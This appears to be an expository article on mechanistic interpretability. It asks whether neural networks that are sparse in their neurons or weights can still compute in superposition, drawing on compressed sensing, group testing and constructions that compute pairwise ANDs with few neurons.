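# Can models that are sparse in the neuron basis still hide computation in superposition?

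## What it means to compute with more features than neurons

A neural network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "inside a quoted string". The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. It offers an explanation for why most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things, which makes the models hard to understand. If a model has more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent several features.

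Several groups have tried to prevent features from sharing neurons by training networks in which most neurons are inactive on any one input, or in which most connections are exactly zero. They then check whether single neurons can be understood on their own. Often they can, up to a point, but it is less clear whether the sharing has gone, or has only shrunk or moved to a part of the network that studying neurons one at a time does not cover.

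### Neurons, layers and directions

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and sets negative ones to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer consists of many neurons that receive the same inputs, so its weights form a matrix W. With ReLU, the layer's output is ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the vector of inputs and b the vector of biases. A neuron's fan-in is its number of nonzero input weights.

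Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, the words and word fragments of the text. MLP layers contain the neurons just described and work on each token separately. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to one, as do the neurons in later layers.

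The activations of a layer with m neurons are a list of m numbers, or a vector in m-dimensional space. The usual hypothesis is that each feature has a direction in that space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input and Wᵢ is its direction. When feature i has a neuron to itself, Wᵢ points along that neuron's axis.

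Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but decided this didn't fit because "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they concede is slightly circular. This looseness affects any count of features.

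The neuron basis describes a layer's activity by its individual neurons, with one coordinate for each. A non-neuron basis describes the same activity by directions that combine several neurons. In an MLP layer, the neuron axes are special because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. An ordinary residual stream has no special axes, because we could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior.

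### Superposition without polysemantic confusion

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up part of any overlapping feature that is also present, an error called interference. Overlap alone does not make a useful code, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adopts a definition of superposition in which the directions overlap and a single decoder can still read every feature back to within a chosen tolerance. Two overlapping features in a wide layer could meet this definition, but the word usually refers to the case where the readable features outnumber the dimensions.

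A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features and a monosemantic neuron to only one. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can appear even when features don't overlap. Suppose two features each have their own neuron in a two-neuron layer. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, the neurons' activations become (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating them back recovers both values exactly. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of coordinates while overlap between features does not. They add that polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity, and that no one has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

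In an appendix to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues point out that a network has no incentive to align its features with the channels of an ordinary residual stream, so we should expect polysemantic channels there even without superposition. They also describe a less familiar form of superposition, in which several features share one neuron and involve no others. A search for features spread across many neurons would miss it.

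### Why rare features can share

Superposition works when only a few of all possible features are present in any one input, a property called feature sparsity. For example, most sentences do not mention a given minor politician and are not inside a quoted string. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features.

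The standard demonstration puts five features into two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues generated inputs of five numbers, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Errors on some features counted more in the training loss, making those features more important. The network compressed the five numbers into two, h = Wx, and then reconstructed all five as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When every feature was always present, the network represented only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

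Shi and colleagues calculate what a network gains by storing two features as an opposite pair. In their example, two independent on-off features, each present with probability p, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2, so it is wrong only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If each feature is present on a tenth of inputs, sharing leads to a mistake on one input in a hundred, while keeping one feature and treating the other as always absent leads to a mistake on one in ten. The decoder misses both features when they cancel, so sharing produces an average of 2p² errors per input, compared with p for keeping only one feature. Sharing is therefore more accurate whenever p is below one half.

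The decoder has to be nonlinear. The best linear readout from h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99% at p = 0.01. Similarly, the linear version of the toy network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

In the pentagon, if all the directions have length one, a fully active feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 for each of the two features farther away. The ReLU removes the negative readings without affecting the true one. A negative bias can remove the positive ones, but it also shrinks the true reading. No bias can correct the errors that arise when several features are active at once. With five independent features, two or more are active together on about 26% of inputs when each is active a fifth of the time, and on about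 8% when each is active a tenth of the time. Olah (2023) makes a similar point in *Distributed Representations*, that features that combine freely fill the whole space of patterns, while features that seldom combine leave gaps where a network can store others. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, makes this idea precise.

### Storing and computing

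In the pentagon, the network only has to store values and recover them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls this representational superposition and distinguishes it from computation in superposition, where sharing neurons helps with the calculation itself. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the latter as a layer evaluating more functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons.

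For inputs that are 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute logical AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. A layer with one monosemantic neuron for every pair of 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. To compute all those ANDs with far fewer neurons, a layer must use each neuron for many of them.

Rare features also make it possible to compute with more features than neurons, but computation has a complication that storage does not. Suppose one neuron contributes both to "A and B" and to "C and D". When A and B are present, the neuron also raises the output for "C and D", and another neuron or a negative bias has to cancel the increase. Elhage and colleagues found neurons that did this in a small network trained to compute absolute values. Inputs that contain A, B, C and D together remain a problem, but they are very uncommon when features are rare.

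Computing with features in superposition can require a much wider network than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how much width computation needs. As Shi and colleagues restate the result, storing n on-off features takes a width that grows only with log n, if the number active at once stays bounded. A network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any ordered list of n ANDs needs a width of at least the order of √(n log n). When n is one million, these widths are about 20 and 4,500, ignoring constants. The lower bound applies to networks that can be set to compute any such list, and a network built for one particular list may need less width. Still, evidence that a layer stores a huge number of features is of little use for estimating how many functions it computes.

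Finding that a function can be read from a layer is also weak evidence that the network computes it for a purpose. Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND of sparse inputs from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. Showing that a trained network computes those ANDs for a purpose requires evidence that something later in the network depends on them.

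### What "sparse" can mean

Feature sparsity is a property of the data, unlike the sparsity constraints that people put on networks. Leo Gao distinguished three of these constraints in a short comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature activates only occasionally; applied to neurons, it means that only a few are nonzero on any one input. Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero, whatever the input. Circuit sparsity means that most features do not interact directly with most other features.

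None of these describes how many features a neuron responds to. A neuron that is inactive on 99% of inputs can still respond to ten unrelated features if each is present on one input in a thousand. Gao comments that weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity if one takes the neurons and residual channels to be the features. Suppose instead that every feature covers five neurons. Then 25 weights could connect a feature in one layer to a feature in the next. If one weight in ten is nonzero, at random, about 93% of feature pairs have at least one connection, so the circuit between features is dense although the weight matrix looks sparse. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, only about 2.5% of pairs are connected. Gao's condition therefore matters a great deal under mild sparsity and much less under extreme sparsity, at least for features that cover only a few neurons.

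Many people also call mixture-of-experts models sparse, but in a different sense. These models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) classes them as weight-dense because almost all of their weights are nonzero. Elhage and colleagues expected such models to have less superposition, since neurons that do not run use no computation, and so dedicating neurons to single features takes less computation. This is only an argument about incentives, so features could still share many neurons within a block.

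### Three claims to check

"This sparse network still uses superposition" can mean any of three things about a layer:

1. It has more features than neurons.
2. It computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.
3. The features that the network uses are not single neurons.

If a layer computes more functions than it has neurons, and later layers use the results, then it also has more features than neurons, because each result is a feature. A layer with more features than neurons cannot give every feature its own neuron. Neither implication holds in reverse. The pair of features turned by 45 degrees is not aligned with the neuron axes, even though there are no more features than neurons, and a residual stream can hold more features than it has dimensions without computing anything.

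Counting features requires a list of them that does not come from the neurons, and a measurement of how well each can be read back. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues that even a convincing count of far more features than neurons does not by itself identify computation in superposition, because it is consistent with several mechanisms. The paper also warns against relying on average error, since a layer that computes enough functions at once can have an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ and still get at least one of them wrong on most inputs.

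Determining how many functions a network computes requires the error on each function separately and an account of how the weights produce the outputs. Researchers can test whether the features in use are single neurons with ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero or its mean to see what depends on it. The neuron is probably the wrong unit if removing one damages several unrelated behaviours, or if one behaviour survives until a whole group of neurons is removed, although redundancy can also cause the second result.

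### Where sharing could remain

Groups of a few neurons are the most obvious place to look for superposition. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts in their weight-sparse models, especially in the harder tasks, were still spread across several components that also did other jobs, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition across such groups may be advantageous. Their models may also have been too narrow, since their widths were in the thousands, while the feature dictionaries other researchers have learned from dense models contain millions of features.

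Many neurons in the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron seem to represent one feature, while the weaker ones mix several, so anyone who inspects only the top examples will call it monosemantic. Some features in the weight-sparse models also carry information in their magnitude beyond being on or off. An explanation that records only whether a neuron fired will omit this information, although it is not superposition in itself.

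Some parts of a transformer, such as the residual stream and attention heads, have no neurons in the ordinary sense. Gao and colleagues limit how many values their layers read from and write to the residual stream at once, but note that this does not directly make the stream sparse. Unlike the weights of an ordinary model, sparse weights distinguish the stream's channels from other directions, because a rotation would fill in the zeros. Many layers still add to the same channels, however. Attention heads, which work in parallel inside an attention layer, can also share a single task. Gao and colleagues cite superposition across heads as the reason earlier work on dense models did not usually find simple attention circuits.

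A feature could also take shape across several layers, with no single layer holding all of it. Shi and colleagues review a method that fits one set of features to many layers at once. It finds some features that most layers write and whose directions drift across layers. This result is equally consistent with features that several layers build jointly and features that form early and that later layers only amplify. The known limits on how many features a given width can hold all apply to one layer at a time, and the survey found no published limit for several layers together.

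## Codes that give each feature a few shared neurons

A layer can represent each feature with a small group of neurons and let the groups overlap. This is a middle case between giving every feature its own neuron and spreading each feature across the whole layer. Elhage and colleagues call such a representation partially basis aligned, because each feature's direction has only a few nonzero entries. It can hold more features than there are neurons, even with almost all activations and weights at zero.

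### Six features in four neurons

Four neurons form six pairs, so six on-off features can each have a different pair. A feature that is present adds 1 to both of its neurons. A later neuron reads the feature on neurons a and b as ReLU(h_a + h_b − 1), where h_a and h_b are the two activations. This is the formula for a logical AND. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose that networks use overlapping codes like this one both to store features and to compute.

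Suppose the feature on neurons 1 and 2, written {1,2}, is the only one present. The activations are (1, 1, 0, 0), and the reading for {1,2} is 1. Four other features share one neuron with it, and their readings are each ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The reading for the last feature, {3,4}, is ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. By symmetry, every reading is correct whenever exactly one feature is present.

If {1,2} and {3,4} are both present, the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1) and all six readings fire, four of them falsely. A better decoder would not help, because {1,3} with {2,4} and {1,4} with {2,3} also produce these activations.

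The other 12 of the 15 possible combinations of two features share a neuron, and each produces a distinct activation pattern. For example, only {1,2} with {1,3} produces (2, 1, 1, 0). The simple readings still make mistakes here, since those for {1,4} and {2,3} also fire. A reading that also subtracts the remaining neurons, ReLU((h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)/2) for the feature {1,2}, is correct in all 12 cases and outputs zero in the three ambiguous ones. However, it needs a nonzero weight from every neuron in the layer.

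If each feature is assigned its own pair of neurons, a layer of 1,000 neurons can hold 499,500 features. Each feature uses 0.2% of the neurons, so the layer is 99.8% zeros when one feature is active, and the matrix of weights that writes the features is also 99.8% zeros. Yet each neuron is shared by 999 features. Measuring only the layer's sparsity would not reveal that it holds about 500 times as many features as neurons.

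When two features appear together, the full code is nearly always ambiguous, because two features chosen at random share a neuron only 0.4% of the time. A layer that uses fewer of the pairs does much better. Suppose 5,000 features each take a different pair, chosen at random from the 499,500. Two active features usually turn on four neurons, which form four pairs besides the features' own, and each of those has about a 1% chance of belonging to another feature. This gives an average of 0.04 false readings per input, rising to about 0.4 with five active features. The layer has five times as many features as neurons, and each neuron serves only about ten of them.

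### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing studies the same problem in general form. Let x be a vector with F entries, one for each feature, of which at most k are nonzero. Let y be the vector of n neuron activations. The code is an n × F matrix W whose column i gives how strongly feature i writes to each neuron. The recovery problem is to find x from y = Wx when n is much smaller than F.

Infinitely many vectors x give the same y, but usually only one of them is sparse. Exact recovery is impossible if two different k-sparse vectors give the same y. W then maps their difference, which has at most 2k nonzero entries, to zero. In the four-neuron code, {1,2} + {3,4} − {1,3} − {2,4} is such a difference, so the code fails at k = 2.

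A random W with on the order of k log(F/k) rows is enough to recover every k-sparse x. The usual decoding method, ℓ1 minimisation, finds the vector whose entries have the smallest total absolute value among all those that would produce y. For a million features, k log(F/k) is about 115 with ten active and about 920 with 100 active, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants.

Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, proved that no linear code can do better than this order if recovery has to tolerate small deviations from exact sparsity. For a fixed matrix, their argument takes a large set of k-sparse vectors that lie far apart and surrounds each with a small ball of slightly altered versions. If n is too small, W must map points from two different balls to the same y. The decoder would then have to return an answer close to both centres, which is impossible.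 They also proved the bound for random matrices that only have to work with constant probability on each input. A nonlinear record could list the k largest values and their positions, which takes on the order of k numbers, so the logarithmic factor comes from representing features as directions.

### Sparse weights do not prevent recovery

The classical results use dense random matrices, in which every feature writes to every neuron. *Combining geometry and combinatorics* (Berinde, Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) showed that sparse matrices can achieve the same scaling. Each column of these matrices has s ones and zeros everywhere else, so each feature writes to s neurons with equal strength.

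The positions of the ones must form an expander, which means that any group of up to k features uses at least (1 − ε)s different neurons per feature on average, for some small ε. This is almost as many as the group would use if its features shared no neurons. Choosing the positions at random can produce such a code with s on the order of log(F/k)/ε and n on the order of ks/ε. For fixed ε, n grows as k log(F/k), as in the dense case.

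Recovery works because an expander nearly preserves the total absolute value of a sparse vector. Some of the total is lost only when features with opposite signs reach the same neuron and cancel. Berinde and colleagues proved that collisions affect at most a fraction ε of the total, so the absolute values in Wx add up to between (1 − 2ε)s and s times the total in x. They call this the RIP-1 property, after the restricted isometry property (RIP), which is the corresponding condition on Euclidean length, and they proved that it is enough for ℓ1 minimisation to succeed.

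These codes also produce sparse activations. At most k features are active and each touches s neurons, so at most ks neurons are nonzero, or about a fraction ε of the layer. The fraction of nonzero weights is about ε/k. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, roughly one neuron in ten and one weight in a hundred are nonzero, up to constant factors.

Berinde and colleagues also tested random sparse matrices with eight ones per column on signals of length 200. They ran 50 trials at each of 1,600 combinations of signal sparsity and number of measurements. ℓ1 minimisation succeeded about as often as theory predicts for dense Gaussian matrices.

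Sparse binary matrices permit recovery even when they lack the ordinary restricted isometry property, which is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. They cannot have that property unless n grows as k². In *Sparsity Lower Bounds for Dimensionality Reducing Maps*, Nelson and Nguyễn (2012) proved that a matrix with the property and the optimal number of rows must have on the order of k log(F/k) nonzero entries in some column, which is a constant fraction of the column. This bound does not rule out sparse codes, because it applies only to matrices with the property.

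The same caution applies to codes without negative entries, which matter here because a neuron's activation after a ReLU cannot be negative. *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Compression with Neuroscience-Based Constraints* (Allen-Zhu, Gelashvili and colleagues, 2014) showed that non-negative matrices typically need at least half as many outputs as inputs to preserve the Euclidean lengths of arbitrary vectors. Expander codes also have no negative entries, but they work because they only have to handle sparse vectors and preserve a different measure of size.

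In a sparse code, most pairs of features don't interfere at all, but the few that do interfere strongly. Two features that write to s neurons each and share one of them have a cosine similarity of 1/s, which is 0.5 when s = 2. In a dense random code with 1,000 neurons, almost every pair of features overlaps, but the typical similarity is only about 0.03.

### How few neurons a feature can use

The expander codes need s to grow with log(F/k), so a feature may use a dozen neurons or more, compared with two in the pair code. *On Model-Based RIP-1 Matrices* (Indyk and Razenshteyn, 2013) gives a short proof of a trade-off that Nachin found in 2010. For any matrix with the RIP-1 property, s log(n/(sk)) must be at least a constant times log(F/k). If s stays fixed, n must therefore grow as a power of F rather than as its logarithm. This is because k active features touch at most sk neurons, and the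 number of different groups of sk neurons limits how many patterns of activity can be told apart.

Group testing, a branch of mathematics, gives exact figures for small codes. Robert Dorfman devised it in 1943 to find the few army recruits with syphilis without testing everyone's blood separately. A laboratory mixes samples, and a mixture tests positive if it contains at least one infected sample. If each person is a feature and each mixture is a neuron, this is a code whose neurons are either on or off.

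A code is k-disjunct if no feature's neurons all lie within the combined neurons of k other features. If at most k features are active, any feature whose neurons are all on must then be active. *Efficient and error-tolerant schemes for non-adaptive complex group testing* (2019) credits Kautz and Singleton with introducing these codes, under the name superimposed codes.

*Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* (Inan, Kairouz and Ozgur, 2017) studies group testing when each item can take part in only a few tests. If each feature has at most k neurons and k features can be active, exact recovery requires at least as many neurons as features. If a feature had no private neuron, meaning one that no other feature uses, then each of its neurons would also belong to another feature. Activating at most k other features would then turn on all of its neurons and produce a false reading. So every feature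 needs a private neuron, which rules out superposition. This is why the full pair code cannot handle two active features.

Inan and colleagues showed that if each feature uses one more neuron, making k + 1, then just (k + 1)√F neurons are enough in total. For two active features, the code arranges 110,889 features in a grid of 333 rows and 333 columns, and divides 999 neurons into three blocks of 333. Each feature uses one neuron from each block, chosen by its row number, its column number, and the sum of the two modulo 333. Any two features share at most one neuron, so two active features can turn on at most two of any other feature's three neurons. The reading ReLU(h_a + h_b + h_c − 2) is therefore zero for every absent feature, even when the activations add up instead of being on or off.

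The table shows what codes of this kind achieve with about 1,000 neurons when every reading has to be right.

| Features active at once | Neurons per feature | Neurons | Features | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |
| 2 | at most 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 999 | 110,889 | 333 |
| 2 | 5 | 995 | 7,880,599 | 39,601 |
| 8 | 9 | 981 | 11,881 | 109 |

These codes limit how many features can be active at once. Shangguan and Ge (2015) proved in *New bounds on the number of tests for disjunct matrices* that any code that handles k active features with fewer neurons than features needs at least about 0.86k² neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons can therefore use such a code only if no more than about 34 features are active at once.

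A network can probably tolerate some mistakes, though, which weakens the constraint considerably. Gandikota, Grigorescu and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly Optimal Sparse Group Testing*, analysed codes that may fail with a small probability over random sets of active items. If each feature has at most s neurons, these codes need close to sk(F/k)^(1/s) neurons in total. That number still grows as a power of F, but a feature no longer needs more than k neurons. For example, the layer with 5,000 random pairs usually handles two active features with two neurons each, which would not be enough if no mistakes were allowed.

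### Fan-in and the percentage of zeros

A simple count shows which kind of weight sparsity limits these codes. Suppose each of F features writes to s of the n neurons, and each neuron has a fan-in of at most c. The features need Fs nonzero weights in total, and the neurons have at most nc, so Fs ≤ nc. Dividing both sides by ns gives

F/n ≤ c/s.

A layer with a fan-in of ten and two neurons per feature can hold at most five times as many features as neurons, which is the ratio in the example with 5,000 random pairs. The full pair code has c = 999 and s = 2, so its limit is 499.5 features per neuron, which it also reaches exactly. If the fan-in is no larger than the number of neurons each feature uses, the layer cannot hold more features than neurons.

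The percentage of zeros sets no such limit. If a fraction p of the weights is nonzero, spread evenly, then c = pF and the inequality becomes s ≤ pn, which does not depend on F. With 1,000 neurons and 0.2% of the weights nonzero, each feature can write to two neurons, however many features there are. The same percentage allows a larger fan-in as the number of inputs grows. If 99.9% of the weights are zero, the average fan-in is one for neurons with 1,000 inputs and 100 for neurons with 100,000 inputs. A model's reported sparsity is therefore hard to interpret without its fan-in.

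Results from group testing give a tighter limit when every reading must be right. Inan and colleagues proved that F/n can then be at most c/(k + 1), and that the code saves no neurons unless the fan-in c exceeds k + 1. With eight features active at once, for example, a neuron must serve at least ten features. Gandikota and colleagues found that when small errors are acceptable, F/n can grow in proportion to c without the factor of 1/(k + 1), as long as each neuron serves few enough features that it is usually off.

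The count assumes that each feature arrives on its own input. In a deep network, a layer's inputs may already hold features in superposition, and one nonzero weight can then carry many features to a neuron. For such a layer, c must be the number of features that affect a neuron, which may be far larger than its number of nonzero weights.

### One active neuron or two

TopK directly limits how many neurons are active by keeping the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero. If K = 1, a layer of n neurons has only n on-off patterns, or n + 1 if all the neurons can be zero. Two features that turn on the same neuron produce the same pattern and can't be told apart by it, so the layer can represent at most n different features by which neuron is on.

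If K = 2, n neurons have n(n − 1)/2 patterns with two active neurons, which is enough for the full pair code. With 1,000 neurons, going from one active neuron to two raises the limit from 1,000 features to 499,500, provided that only one feature is present at a time.

A larger K allows far more patterns, about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ with 1,000 neurons and K = 8. Each combination of active features needs its own pattern, so the layer may hold far fewer useful features than patterns. If exactly four features are always active, the number of ways to choose them must not exceed the number of patterns, which limits F to about 155,000. The same patterns could instead describe eight active features out of 1,000, with one neuron each. TopK fixes the total number of patterns, but the network can use them either for many features of which few can be active together, or for fewer features that combine more freely.

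Even the limit for K = 1 is looser if a neuron's magnitude can indicate which feature is active. For example, one neuron could take the value 1, 2 or 3 to indicate three different features. A layer of 1,000 neurons could then distinguish 3,000 features with only one neuron active at a time. A single ReLU can't pick out the middle value, because it can only detect that the activation is above some threshold. But ReLU(h − 1) − 2ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 3) equals 1 when h is 2, and 0 when h is 1 or 3, so a weighted sum of three neurons in the next layer can. However, the three features cannot be active together, their strengths cannot vary freely, and noise limits how many distinguishable values a neuron can take.

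### What a single layer can read

Compressed sensing lets the decoder solve an optimisation problem over all F features at once. A neuron in the next layer can only take one weighted sum, add a bias and apply a nonlinear function. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how limiting this restriction is in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

They proved that reading every feature with a fixed weighted sum requires n to be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(F/k), and that k² log F is enough. The ℓ1 decoder needs only k log(F/k). To see where the square comes from, suppose each reading must have an error below one half. If k features can be active, it is enough for each to contribute less than 1/(2k) to any other feature's reading. Random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, so n has to grow as k². The lower bound shows that choosing better directions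 barely helps. If n is too small, some reading picks up too much from at least 2k other features. At least k of these errors have the same sign, so they add up when those k features are active together.

A bias and a ReLU do not change the result for on-off features. A ReLU never reverses the order of two totals, so if its output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the weighted sum would too. Garg and colleagues also point out that the direction used to read a feature need not be the direction that represents it. The subtracting readout in the four-neuron example relies on this difference.

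These guarantees cover every possible combination of k features, but a network may only need to handle typical ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that with random directions, a weighted sum usually succeeds for any given set of active features when n is on the order of k log F. Interference from different features has random signs and partly cancels, so it grows as √k instead of k. For a million features, ten of them active, Vompa's formula gives about 1,500 neurons for a 99% chance that every reading on a given noiseless input has an error below one half. Garg and colleagues' random construction needs about 26,000 neurons to cover all combinations with the same confidence.

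Vompa's result narrows the gap between a single layer and a compressed-sensing decoder, but it assumes the directions are random and independent of which features are active. It also concerns dense directions, so it does not show how well one layer can recover features from a code with only two or three neurons per feature.

The limits from compressed sensing are therefore upper bounds on superposition. If the best decoder cannot recover the features from a layer's activations, the next layer cannot either. But a network with only one step for decoding may fail even where the best decoder succeeds. A network with several layers could come closer to the limit by decoding in steps. Some decoders repeatedly find the feature that best matches the activations, subtract its contribution and search again, removing interference as they go. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement related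 iterative decoders, but this does not establish that trained transformers do.

The bounds also assume that any k features may occur together. Indyk and Razenshteyn studied inputs whose active features come in blocks of b, and found that RIP-1 matrices then need only on the order of k(1 + log(F/k)/log b) rows. Blocks of 100 shrink the logarithmic term by a factor of more than four. If features in language tend to occur in the same groups, a layer could hold more of them than the general formula allows.

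## Sparse wiring that computes every pairwise AND

Groups of shared neurons can compute new features as well as store existing ones. The standard test case is the universal AND problem of Hänni and colleagues. A layer receives m on-off features, at most k of which are on at once, and must compute the AND of every pair with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. It succeeds if, for each pair, a fixed weighted sum of the neurons' activations is within a small error ε of the correct AND on every allowed input.

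A looser condition would require only that some threshold on the weighted sum separate the inputs where the AND is true from the rest. Hänni and colleagues rejected it because later layers might not be able to use the results. The sums on either side of the threshold could be arbitrarily close together, and then there may be no MLP layer of any width that makes the AND of two such features separable.

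### Neurons that read random subsets

In the construction, each neuron reads a small random subset of the features. Each input weight is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and every bias is −1. If k of these features are active, the neuron outputs ReLU(k − 1), which is 0 unless at least two are active. A later layer reads "A and B" by averaging the activations of all the neurons that read both A and B.

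With m = 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, each neuron reads about 50 features, each feature reaches about 500 neurons, and each pair of features shares about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons. If only A and B are on, all 25 of their shared neurons output 1, so the average is 1. If only A is on, they all output 0. If a third feature, C, is on along with A and B, it raises the output of about one in 20 of these neurons by 1.

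| Active features | Expected reading for "A and B" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1.05 |
| A and C | 0.05 |
| C and D | 0.0025 |

So 10,000 neurons compute 499,500 ANDs, about 50 per neuron, although 95% of the input weights are zero. The activations are sparse too. About 25 neurons are active when two features are on, and about 230 are active when five are on.

The table gives averages, and some pairs do worse. The worst pair probably shares only about five neurons, so a single neuron that also reads C produces an error of 0.2. Still, only about one in ten million combinations of a pair and a third feature gives an error of one half or more. Errors grow as more features become active. A pair with one active member has an average false reading of 0.2 when five features are active and 0.45 when ten are. With ten active, a later neuron can no longer rely on a threshold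 of one half.

This readout needs sparse weights because the expected error from one extra feature is p. If p were 0.5, the readout for "A and B" would average 0.5 whenever A and C were on. But p cannot be too small. At p = 0.01, a pair of features would share one neuron on average, and about 37% of pairs would share none.

The same idea extends to larger ANDs. For three features, the bias becomes −2 and the readout averages the neurons connected to all three. For a triple to share 25 of the 10,000 neurons, p must rise to about 0.14, so larger ANDs need denser wiring.

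### What the proof guarantees

Hänni and colleagues set p to (log m)²/√n, where n is the number of neurons, and prove that on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons are enough. Their proof assumes that the features are strictly on or off, that k stays fixed as m grows, and that each feature arrives on its own input. It also assumes that the designer knows the full wiring when choosing the readout weights.

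This is far fewer neurons than pairs only when m is enormous. Shi and colleagues point out that (log m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. That is one-twentieth of the number of pairs, but dividing by ε² for an error of 0.1 raises the required number of neurons above the number of pairs. For 1,000 features, (log m)⁸ is already about 200 times the number of pairs. The example works with 10,000 neurons because it has very few features on at once and its errors need to be small only in most cases, while the proof has to cover every pair and every allowed input.

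### Features that arrive in superposition

When the inputs are themselves in superposition, Hänni and colleagues build the readout of the features into the neurons' weights. The number of neurons then has to grow as √m/ε², times powers of log m, because each neuron also picks up readout errors from features that are off.

Suppose the example's 1,000 features arrive along random directions in a 500-dimensional vector, with two of them on. Each absent feature's reading is then off by about 0.06. A neuron that reads 50 features sums 50 such errors, which typically total about 0.45. Averaging over neurons does not remove this error, because the ReLU keeps only the positive part. The reading for a pair with one active member would be about 0.18 too high on average.

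Each neuron's weight vector is now a sum of about 50 feature directions. If those directions are dense, the weight matrix is dense too, even though each neuron still reads only a few features. A weight-sparse network would therefore also need a sparse code for its inputs. The construction produces such a code for its outputs, since each AND appears on only about 25 of the 10,000 neurons. But a neuron in the next layer that reads 50 of these ANDs would still need roughly 1,250 nonzero weights.

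In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) determine how wide the stored vector must be for its ANDs to be readable when features have random Gaussian directions. In their model, the stored vector is the sum of the k active features' directions. Each pair of features has its own threshold unit, which reads the stored vector along the sum of the pair's two directions. Without interference, the unit's total would be the number of features in the pair that are on (0, 1 or 2), so the obvious threshold is 1.5.

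The required width depends on the threshold and on how strictly one counts errors. These are the limits when log k is negligible beside log m:

| Requirement | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero | 16 k log m | 4 k log m |
| The probability that every output is right approaches one | 8 k log m | 2 k log m |

The figure of 16 comes from bounding the largest interference. In a vector of width d, the interference in one unit has a standard deviation of about √(2k/d). Most errors come from the roughly km pairs with one active member, and the largest interference among them is about √(2 log m) standard deviations. This stays below the margin of one half when d > 16 k log m.

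Getting every output right on most inputs takes only half this width, because errors come in clusters. All the pairs that contain an absent feature share its reading, so one bad reading causes many errors. The rare inputs with a bad reading raise the expected number of errors much more than they raise the chance of any error. In one extreme simulation, none of the 4,096 sampled inputs produced an error, although the expected number of errors per input was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Moving the threshold from 1.5 towards 2 doubles the margin for pairs with one active member, which divides the required width by four.

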